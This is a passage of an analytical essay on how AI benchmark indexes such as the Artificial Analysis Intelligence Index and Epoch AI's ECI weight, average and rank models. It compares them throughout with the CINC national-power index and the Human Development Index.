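| Points at the Intelligence Index's current weights, out of 15 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Gemini leads by 11 points on right answers alone and by 3 when wrong answers are subtracted, but Claude Opus 4.5 leads at the Intelligence Index's current weights. Which model leads depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose can kill someone, while a wrong answer in a pub quiz is no worse than no answer.

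Subtracting wrong answers can also produce a negative score. In January only five models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience's own scale, so the others did no better than a model that refused to answer anything. The Intelligence Index doesn't show this, because its two components can't go below zero. A model that refused all 3,000 questions would never hallucinate and would get 5 of the 15 points, nearly as many as Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

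AutomationBench-AA, the test of office workflows, deducts for harm in another way. Each task has objectives for the model to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. A guardrail might be that a customer's existing records stay intact. If the model breaks any guardrail, Artificial Analysis scores the task zero. Otherwise the score is the percentage of objectives the model achieved.

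AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for unfinished work but scores a workflow zero if the model breaks a guardrail. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but it achieved every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of the workflows. The lower figure is more useful to anyone who needs the whole job done, but Artificial Analysis publishes it separately and leaves it out of the Index. Zero is also a lenient score for a model that deletes a customer's records, because a model that does nothing gets the same score. AutomationBench-AA counts for only 5% of the Index in any case.

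Artificial Analysis also runs Harvey LAB-AA, a stricter test of legal work that is not part of the Index. A document gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

Neither headline score includes the time people spend checking a model's work. This can matter more than the computing bill. Take a programming change that needs an hour of a developer's time, or 20 minutes to check if a model has written it. If the model's version is no good, the developer still has to spend the hour. The average time saved is:

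minutes saved = 60 × share of acceptable changes − 20

At the launch of version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 28%. If these scores are roughly the share of acceptable changes, Claude Opus 5.5 saves the developer 7.6 minutes per change, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wastes 3.2 minutes. DeepSeek's gross score is about 60% of Claude's, but its net effect would be negative, so the developer would be better off without it.

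A weak model is the closest parallel to the populous countries in Beckley's argument. Its successes are real, but finding them among its failures takes so much work that it saves little or no time. The break-even point depends on the task. If checking took 5 minutes instead of 20, both models would save time.

### Skills outside the tests

Indexes can leave out costs, as well as skills that no indicator measures. Arena distinguished between measures that are incomplete and measures that distort. He admitted that his own index of military power was "hopelessly incomplete", since it left out logistics and morale, among other things, but he worried more about distortion. A missing indicator distorts a comparison only if the countries, or models, differ on what is missing.

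The Intelligence Index mainly tests English text, but it includes some images. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include an image. These questions carry about 2.7% of the Index's weight. GDP.pdf, which carries another 5%, gives images of document pages to models that can process them. Artificial Analysis otherwise tests visual reasoning separately, and its Multilingual Index has about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, including Yoruba and Burmese.

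These gaps hardly matter to an English-speaking programmer. But a hospital in Yangon that wants to summarise patient notes in Burmese could be badly misled, because two models with the same Intelligence Index score may differ greatly in Burmese. The score could overstate or understate how useful a model would be to the hospital, and the hospital couldn't tell which from the Index alone.

Epoch AI's 59 benchmarks cover a wider range of skills, including chess puzzles, fiction writing, computer-aided design and the use of a computer desktop, but none tests speech. Even a skill that is included may have little effect on the score, because the ECI mainly reflects what the benchmarks have in common.

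### When a test becomes too easy

CINC has used the same six indicators since its publication in 1972, and the only replacement within them is the switch from iron to steel in 1896. The Intelligence Index changed its tests several times between January and early December 2026, going through ten versions, from 4.0 to 5.0.2.

The main reason is saturation. By January, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.7%. At a weight of 10%, this difference would be worth 0.02 points on the Index. Version 4.0 dropped AIME 2025 and two other saturated tests, which VentureBeat describes as staples of AI companies' marketing. Changes to the Index since then have greatly altered the scores of models that had not changed.

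| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three saturated tests out; GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience and the physics problems of CritPt in | Top score fell from 73 to about 50 |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench (following instructions) out; harder versions of three other tests | GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 57 to 46 |
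| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders | Most models moved by less than a point; the largest rise was 2.7 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September | GPQA Diamond (science questions) out; AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA in; harder Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 to 51 |
| 5.0 | October | FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science in; GDPval-AA and two others out; new versions of three tests | GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 to 32 |

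When version 4.0 came out, The Decoder reported that the previous top score was 73. A reader who compared that with the new top score of about 50 might have concluded that AI had become a third worse. The August revision, by contrast, shows that changing the grader matters little, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader but mostly kept the same questions, and the same models stayed at the top.

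Replacing an index's tests can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second under version 4.2 of its index. Under version 4.3, later that month, they tied at 53. Under version 5.0, on 27 October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored no more than 55. The changes to the tests reversed the two models' order within eight weeks.

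Version 5.0 also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Much of the 12-point gap comes from two new or revised tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had yet to release it for download, trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 31 on HLE-Diamond. Weighted at 15% and 10%, these deficits account for 6.9 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model. The older version may have overrated open-weight models by leaving out research work, but the jump from 3 to 12 doesn't mean that they fell 9 points further behind in October.

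Replacing easy tests also lowers scores, an effect that has no parallel in CINC. In January the best model solved 11.6% of the physics problems. By October there was a revised set of 70 problems, and seven leading models had solved 30 of them on every attempt. Artificial Analysis removed those 30 and kept the 40 hard ones, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models would solve the other 30 every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so removing the easy problems lowered both scores and widened the gap from 6 points to 11.

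An evaluator who keeps dropping saturated benchmarks ends up with an index of what models still find difficult. That is sensible for ranking the best models, but a score of 58 then understates how much of its ordinary work a model can do. CINC has the opposite problem. Steel output still separates countries very well, with China far ahead, but its importance in winning a war has changed since 1816. That change doesn't show up in the steel data, whereas saturation is easy to see in benchmark scores.

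Correlates of War keeps its indicators fixed so that scholars can compare 1816 with 2022. Artificial Analysis gave up that kind of comparison in the Intelligence Index, and with version 5.0 it launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one scale. Epoch AI uses a single index both to compare current models and to track progress, by keeping old benchmarks in the fit even when they no longer distinguish the leading models. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is one such benchmark, and it still helps to place the weaker models of 2023 on the same scale.

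## How scaling and averaging can hide a weakness

An index that covers every skill that matters can still hide a weakness in the way it combines scores. CINC and the Intelligence Index both use the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, which lets high scores fully make up for low ones. Other kinds of average let high scores make up for low ones only partly, or not at all.

### Three averages of one model

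Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. Raschka (2026) gives its category scores as 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the four scores divided by four. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. The minimum is the lowest score.

arithmetic mean = (40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) ÷ 4 = 26.05

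geometric mean = fourth root of (40.6 × 18.9 × 13.0 × 31.7) = 23.7

minimum = 13.0

The arithmetic mean nearly matches the official total, but Raschka warns that the two can differ. The official total uses a frozen rating for AA-Briefcase, while his category scores use the published rating, which can still change.

A model with the same score in every category gets that score from all three averages. The more uneven the profile, the further the averages drift apart:

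| Scores in the four categories | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.6, 18.9, 13.0, 31.7 (Mistral Large 4) | 26.0 | 23.7 | 13.0 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 10 |

Because its scores are uneven, Mistral Large 4's geometric mean is lower than its arithmetic mean, but only by 2.3 points. The gap is 18 points for the invented model in the last row. With the geometric mean, the effect of an improvement also depends on the category. One more point in any category raises Mistral Large 4's arithmetic mean by 0.25, but its geometric mean rises by 0.44 for one more point in science and by only 0.14 for one more in knowledge work.

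To tell whether the score of 26.0 hides a weakness, it helps to compare Mistral Large 4 with another model, because its low science score could just mean that science has the hardest tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the same version of the Index and 59.8 in science. Mistral Large 4 therefore has 45% of Claude's total but only 22% of its science score. A laboratory that knew only the two totals would expect Mistral's model to do about twice as well in science as it does.

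### When each average is right

The arithmetic mean suits work that consists of separate jobs. Suppose a company gives a model 100 jobs, 25 from each category, and the category scores are success rates. Mistral Large 4 and a model that scores 26 in every category will both finish about 26 jobs, so the company has no reason to prefer either. Compensation is harmless here because failing one job, such as a physics problem, doesn't affect the value of another, such as a finished spreadsheet.

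Using the arithmetic mean is a mistake when every job needs all four skills. If a job has one step from each category and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing it is the product of the four scores. Mistral Large 4 would finish 32 of every 10,000 jobs, and the even model would finish 46. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product, so it is the better summary for such work. Real steps are seldom independent, though. For example, a model that notices its mistakes can repair an early step later.

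The minimum is the right summary when the scarcest ingredient limits the result. A country with 1,000 tanks, 400 trained crews and fuel for 700 tanks can send only 400 tanks into battle, and more tanks won't help. For most other purposes, the minimum ignores too much information. Mistral Large 4 could double its coding score without changing its minimum.

For states, the choice matters most at the extremes. The invented State A would still have a CINC of 19.2% after disbanding its army and ending all military spending, but its geometric mean and minimum would both be zero. A score of zero seems right for a war next month, but less so for one in five years, by which time State A could have turned its steel into weapons.

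### Why the geometric mean needs a real zero

A geometric mean multiplies the indicators together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. It therefore makes sense only if zero on each indicator means there is none of what it measures. This is true of zero soldiers and zero tons of steel. It is also true of zero correct answers, at least on a test with no lucky guesses, although a model that fails every hard physics problem may still know a lot of physics.

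Zero on AA-Briefcase is different because Artificial Analysis chose which rating counts as zero. The company converts ratings with the formula (rating − 500) ÷ 2000, so a model rated 500 gets zero even if it produces usable files. Suppose an index consists of AA-Briefcase and one ordinary test. Model X is rated 700 on AA-Briefcase and gets 40% on the test, while Model Y is rated 1100 and gets 15%.

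| Rating that counts as zero | X's two scores | Y's two scores | Arithmetic means | Geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 and 40 | 30 and 15 | X 25, Y 22.5 | X 20.0, Y 21.2 |
| 300 | 20 and 40 | 40 and 15 | X 30, Y 27.5 | X 28.3, Y 24.5 |

Moving the zero by 200 rating points reverses the order of the geometric means. The arithmetic means both rise by 5, so X's lead stays at 2.5. But changing the unit, by dividing by 1500 instead of 2000, gives AA-Briefcase more influence on an arithmetic mean. It multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking by geometric mean doesn't change. An index builder should therefore avoid the geometric mean when unsure of the zero and be careful with the arithmetic mean when unsure of the unit.

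The ECI shouldn't be combined with other scores in a geometric mean, because its zero is arbitrary. CINC's shares have a real zero, but too many of them are zero. Between 1816 and 2001, 56% of the entries for individual states and years show no iron or steel production. A plain geometric mean would give each of those states a power of zero for that year, whatever the size of its army.

### The Human Development Index

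The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran into these problems when it changed its Human Development Index (HDI) in 2010. The HDI rates countries on life expectancy, schooling and income. It converts each of them to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

UNDP first takes the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. It averaged the three scores arithmetically until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean.

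Rodríguez, who was head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He wrote that a gain in one dimension now counts most where a country has least, whereas under the old formula it counted the same whatever the country's level in that dimension. Critics had complained that the new formula made Africa look worse, and he replied that the effect was small. Africa's HDI was 62.3% of the world's, compared with 64.1% under the old formula.

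In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010), then a research director at the World Bank, agreed that letting a high score fully offset a low one had been a flaw, but he objected to the geometric mean adopted to fix it. He calculated how much extra income would raise a country's HDI by as much as one more year of life expectancy would. The amount was $8,800 in Qatar and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. Part of this gap comes from the HDI's use of the logarithm of income, but he found that the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life further, especially in poor countries.

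Zimbabwe's figure is so low because its income, $176 per person adjusted for prices, was almost at the lower bound of $163. Its income score was therefore about 0.01, and the geometric mean multiplies the other scores by that. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) quotes a later calculation by Ravallion that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, through better health alone.

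Zimbabwe's HDI depended heavily on the lower bound for income. With a bound of $100 instead of $163, its income score would have been 0.08, and its HDI would have been about 0.27 instead of 0.14. The same change would have raised an arithmetic mean by only 0.02. UNDP had set the zero point for every country at $163, which was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, its worst year.

Rodríguez answered that the dollar figures don't put a price on life. He argued that the HDI measures what people are able to do and be, and that the high figure for Qatar only shows that more income adds little to those abilities in a rich country. Ravallion found it odd to call the trade-offs irrelevant while praising the new formula for allowing less substitution, since substitution involves trade-offs. He was right on this point, because a government trying to raise its HDI would follow those trade-offs, whatever UNDP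 meant by them.

The two men still agreed that some limit on compensation was desirable. Anand disagrees and recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, arguing that a year of life should count the same in every country. He also disputes UNDP's claim that the geometric mean would not let changes in any dimension go unnoticed. If a country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, and its life expectancy score then rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean goes from 0.3 to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at zero.

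Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies a curve that flattens at higher values to each dimension and then takes an ordinary average. A gain in one dimension counts for more when a country scores low in that dimension, but how much it counts doesn't depend on the other dimensions. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indexes have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but give less sensible rankings, and proposed a way to build an index with neither fault.

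Anand's moral objection doesn't apply to AI models, since nobody is wronged if a point in physics counts for more in one model's score than in another's. Values near zero still cause the same problem, though.

### Ten abilities and one zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, built an AI index that resembles the HDI as it was before 2010. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, test each with tasks adapted from human tests, and give each a weight of 10%. A model that scores 100% counts as AGI. Their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were as follows, with each ability on a scale from 0 to 100:

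| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI score (arithmetic mean)** | **27** | **57** |

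GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, even though it was no better at storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should fall when abilities are uneven. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For any p other than zero, the formula is:

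average = (mean of each score raised to the power p) raised to the power 1/p

With p = 1, the generalized mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one.

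| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati's figures for GPT-5 average 58, one point more than the original.)

GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 even though one of its ten scores is zero, because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the full score to keep the product from being zero. With one billionth, the mean would be about 8, and with one hundredth, about 39. If GPT-5 scored 30 instead of zero for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean would rise to roughly 55. The geometric mean of 16 is therefore a poor guide to the other nine abilities.

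Averaging over many exponents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When one score is zero, every negative exponent gives a result close to zero, so the negative half of Fourati's range adds almost nothing to the average. A model that scored 100 on nine of the ten abilities and 0 on long-term memory would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but would score about 38 on his measure.

Whether 38 is fairer than 90 depends on how much the other nine abilities rely on the missing one. A model without long-term memory can't learn a company's habits over a month, but it can still write a program in an afternoon. Developers also work around the gap by having models reread long documents at the start of every session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are costly and break down on tasks that take days or weeks. Giving models tasks of that length would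 test this claim, which the choice of exponent can't settle.

Fourati offers some support for his measure from other benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24 on his measure, which is closer than 58 to the roughly 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6% on a different reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on any benchmark depends on how hard its makers made it. A comparison with GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which GPT-5.1 scored 88%, would have supported the opposite conclusion.

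Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A model with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories gets 9 points from those two abilities, and so does a model with 90% for knowledge and 0% for speed. He argues that the first model lacks something essential to general intelligence, while the second is merely slow. The geometric mean doesn't fix this, because it also treats all ten abilities alike, so a zero for speed lowers the score as much as a zero for memory.

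Both models are now old, so the figures are better evidence about the formulas than about AI today. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, still used the 2025 table. Fourati also applied his measure to some newer models, using 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67. Its arithmetic mean on those benchmarks is 72, so the penalty was small for a model with no score below 23.

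The same 17 benchmarks contain a case where the kind of average decides the ranking:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.1 falls behind on the geometric mean because it scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. The geometric mean shows this weakness more clearly, which matters to someone who wants a model to operate a computer. But it also magnifies trivial differences between low scores. On a set of very hard competition problems, the two models scored 1.0% and 1.6%, and this gap affects the geometric mean as much as a gap between 50% and 80% would.

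An average can hide a weakness even within a single ability. GPT-5 scores 60 for hearing and speech, with full marks for recognising speech and 67% for its voice, but zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Mistral Large 4's 13.0 in science averages its results on research workflows and physics problems, so the model could be much worse at one than the other.

### Who else is in the comparison

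Because CINC adds shares of a world total, a state that joins or leaves the data can distort the comparison between two others, as Kadera and Sorokin showed in *Measuring national power*.

Suppose a simplified CINC has two indicators, steel and troops, and the world has 100 units of each. State C has 10 units of steel and 32 of troops, and State D has 20 of each. Adding a new state with 100 units of troops and no steel then raises the world total for troops to 200.

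| | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean before | (0.10 + 0.32) ÷ 2 = 0.21 | (0.20 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.20 |
| Arithmetic mean after | (0.10 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.13 | (0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.15 |
| Geometric mean before | √(0.10 × 0.32) = 0.179 | √(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.200 |
| Geometric mean after | √(0.10 × 0.16) = 0.126 | √(0.20 × 0.10) = 0.141 |

State D overtakes State C although neither has gained or lost any troops. The newcomer halves every other state's share of the troops, which has the same effect on the comparison as halving the weight of troops in the index. This lowers State C's score more than State D's, because troops are State C's strength.

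With the geometric mean, State C has 89% of State D's score both before and after the newcomer joins. The newcomer's arrival multiplies both scores by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Kadera and Sorokin therefore proposed a geometric version of CINC for comparing pairs of states. This version puts State D ahead from the start, so its ranking of the two states stays the same but differs from the original one. It would also give the newcomer a score of zero, because the newcomer has no steel.

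These changes of order matter for power-transition theory, which predicts war when a rising state overtakes a dominant one. Kadera and Sorokin found that CINC shows some transitions that never happened, misses some that did, and misdates others. These errors produce false connections between transitions and conflict. Their evidence comes from the major powers, a small group in which every arrival or departure matters. In the data for all states, the problem is usually minor because most new states are tiny. The main exception is China, which entered in 1860 with a CINC of 0.174, so the other states' shares shrank. States whose scores depended on large populations lost the most.

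### AI scores that depend on other models

A model's percentage of correct answers doesn't depend on which other models are tested. When a new model solves 90% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, every other model keeps its score. Most of the Intelligence Index consists of such percentages, and adding a model can't change the order of two others on those parts. Three other kinds of AI score do depend on the comparison group.

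An average win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model beats a rival, over all tasks and all rivals. HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford University, has ranked models in this way. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show the fault with three models and nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after Model 4 joins |
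|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, Models 1 and 2 each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and tie for first place. Model 4 then joins without changing the order of the other three on any task. Model 2 beats Model 4 on all nine tasks, but Model 1 beats it on only six, so Model 2 now has 19 wins and Model 1 has 16. A developer could exploit this by entering an extra model that loses to the developer's flagship on every task but beats a competitor on some.

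Elo ratings have a similar problem when results don't fit on one scale. Suppose models X and Y each win half of their matches against each other. A new model, Z, wins half of its matches against Y but three quarters of those against X. If each pair plays equally often, a plain Elo calculation rates Y about 60 points above X, even though X and Y split their matches evenly. A 60-point difference on AA-Briefcase changes a model's Intelligence Index score by just under half a point.

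Artificial Analysis keeps such shifts out of the Index by freezing ratings, but each rating still depends on the comparison group used to set it. A model that joined in October faced different opponents from one that joined in December, and each keeps its original rating.

A model's ECI score depends on the comparison group because the other models' results affect the estimates of how difficult the benchmarks are. Earlier, model R came out 10 points above model Q only because model P's results made the second benchmark, which R took, look 10 points harder than the first, which Q took. If we add a model S that scores 50% on both, its results make the benchmarks look equally hard. The best fit is a compromise, with the second benchmark roughly 5 points harder, so R's lead over Q shrinks to about 5 points even though neither model has taken another test.

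Adding S changes the estimate, but probably for the better, because S provides information about the benchmarks. The newcomer in the steel example provided no information about States C and D. Adding one more model to a fit of 264 should also have much less effect than S does among four.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt treat a benchmark with several tasks as an election, in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. This lets them apply a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In their version, no method that combines only rankings can meet four conditions at once:

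- No single task dictates the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.
- The method works for every possible pattern of rankings.

Average win rates break the condition about other models. Zhang and Hardt measured how badly on eleven benchmarks that use win rates. They ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the rest for the group whose addition would change that ranking most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. This is close to a worst case because they looked for the most disruptive group, and adding ordinary new models will usually change the ranking less.

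Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, and adding models to such a benchmark can't change how the others rank. So for seven of these benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models' scores on that task without changing which model is better. If half of the answers are random, every lead on the task is half as large, just as the newcomer's troops halved State C's lead over State D. Because smaller leads on a task count for less in the average, the experiment in effect varied the weights of the tasks.

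They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which is how much the ranking of the models differs from task to task. On GLUE, a set of nine similar language tasks with low diversity, the most damaging choice of noise reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. On OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, it reversed 54%. Across the seven benchmarks and three artificial ones, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96.

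The 54% figure comes from extreme noise, which nearly removes some tasks from the average. But even when at least half the answers in every task stayed intact, so that no task lost more than half its influence, 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM changed places. By comparison, the largest weights in the Intelligence Index are three times the smallest, and nobody can say they are exactly right. A lead of a point or two on a diverse index may therefore result from its weights.

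Equal weights wouldn't give the tasks equal influence, because influence also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If the leading models range from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with a weight of 5%, that benchmark can separate them by 3 points on the Index. A benchmark with a weight of 15% can separate them by only 1.5 points if their scores range from 50% to 60%.

An evaluator could get a perfectly stable ranking by using one task, or many copies of it, but would then miss a model's weakness at anything else. Diverse tasks can reveal the weakness, but they make the ranking depend more on the weights. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a way around Arrow's theorem for benchmarks that combine rankings. The theorem requires a method that can handle every possible pattern of disagreement between task rankings. If the rankings from real tasks follow a restricted pattern, a method may be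 able to satisfy all the other conditions. How serious the problem is then depends on how much model rankings differ between real benchmarks.

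## Whether one ability lies behind the scores

Steel and soldiers are parts of a country's power, so CINC rates a country as more powerful if it builds more steelworks, even if nothing else about it changes. Statisticians call such an index formative, because its indicators make up the thing it measures. In a reflective index, the indicators are effects of one hidden cause. For example, a fever raises the temperature readings from a patient's mouth, ear and armpit.

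The ECI is a reflective index, meaning its formula treats every benchmark score as the effect of a single ability, plus noise. This gives defenders of headline scores their best reply to the comparison with CINC. The invented State A could combine half the world's steel with a small army because making steel and fighting are separate things. But if one ability produces all of an AI model's scores, no model can be excellent at three kinds of work and hopeless at a fourth. A single number would then lose little information, and even the Intelligence Index, an ordinary average, would measure that ability decently.

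A missing indicator would also matter less to the ECI than to CINC. Removing steel from CINC would change what it measures, while the ECI without one of its 59 benchmarks would measure the same ability a little less precisely.

All this depends on whether such an ability exists. If it does, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on seemingly unrelated ones.

### How far the benchmarks agree

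Benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks by rank correlation and found a median of 0.73 over all pairs. Rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. With five models, moving the best one down to third place and leaving the rest in order gives 0.7.

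Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks put two models in the same order about 80% of the time, and 0.68 means about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. A mathematics test therefore predicts the order of models on a coding test almost as well as on another mathematics test, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of "a common factor driving AI capabilities". The individual correlations are rough, though, because some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

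A principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, called the first component. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. If one ability determined every score, the first component would account for all the differences between models (the variance). Each component would account for about a twelfth of the variance if there were twelve benchmarks with nothing in common.

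In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the data behind the ECI explains about half the variance. Its main weights run from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it is close to a plain average. Epoch AI also ran the analysis on random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than anything in the random data, the second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than chance would produce.

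The component analysis adds less to the correlations than it seems to, because both describe the same agreement between benchmarks. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share follows directly:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Their average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81%. The actual share was 79.4%. Epoch AI's share is probably lower because its benchmarks are more varied and include video, computer games and desktop use. Its share is also less certain because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates based on the five most similar models.

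High correlations between benchmark scores don't prove that one ability causes them. A country with more people usually has more soldiers, city-dwellers and factories, so a component analysis of CINC's six indicators would probably find a large first component. That component would mostly reflect the country's size, and it wouldn't show that a single ability produces both steel and soldiers.

AI models also differ in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in ordinary analyses of benchmark scores appears to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger models may well be better at everything, but developers choose a model's size, and size need not improve scores through one general skill.

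Psychologists have argued for a century over whether a single ability lies behind people's test scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates two meanings of general intelligence. One is a statistical summary of how people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The other is a single capacity that causes them to do well. The statistical pattern can exist without such a capacity, for instance if different tests draw on overlapping sets of skills.

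### Models from different years

Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes with vocabulary, because both grow with age. Release dates can have the same effect on benchmarks. Suppose three new models beat three old ones on both a coding test and a vision test:

| Model | Released | Place in coding | Place in vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2023 | 4 | 6 |
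| E | 2023 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 2023 | 6 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.54 over all six models but −1 among the three from 2026, so the best model at coding is the worst at vision. Someone choosing a model today only cares about those three.

Epoch AI warns that its correlations have this problem. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models understand long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and other benchmarks may rank some of these models differently.

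Benchmark scores should correlate less among models of one generation than across all years, even if a general ability exists. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a separate skill for each benchmark, and that these skills have a standard deviation of 7 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across models from all years, two benchmarks would correlate at 20² ÷ (20² + 7²) = 0.89. If its standard deviation is only 5 points among models from the same few months, the correlation would fall to 5² ÷ (5² + 7²) = 0.34. General ability would exist in both cases, but it would be a worse guide to which current model is better at a given task.

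Zhu tried to measure this effect by removing the part of each score that the model's release date could predict. This lowered the first factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The adjustment may also remove too much. Newer models are better, so if a general ability exists, release date will predict much of its growth, and Zhu's method will remove that growth too.

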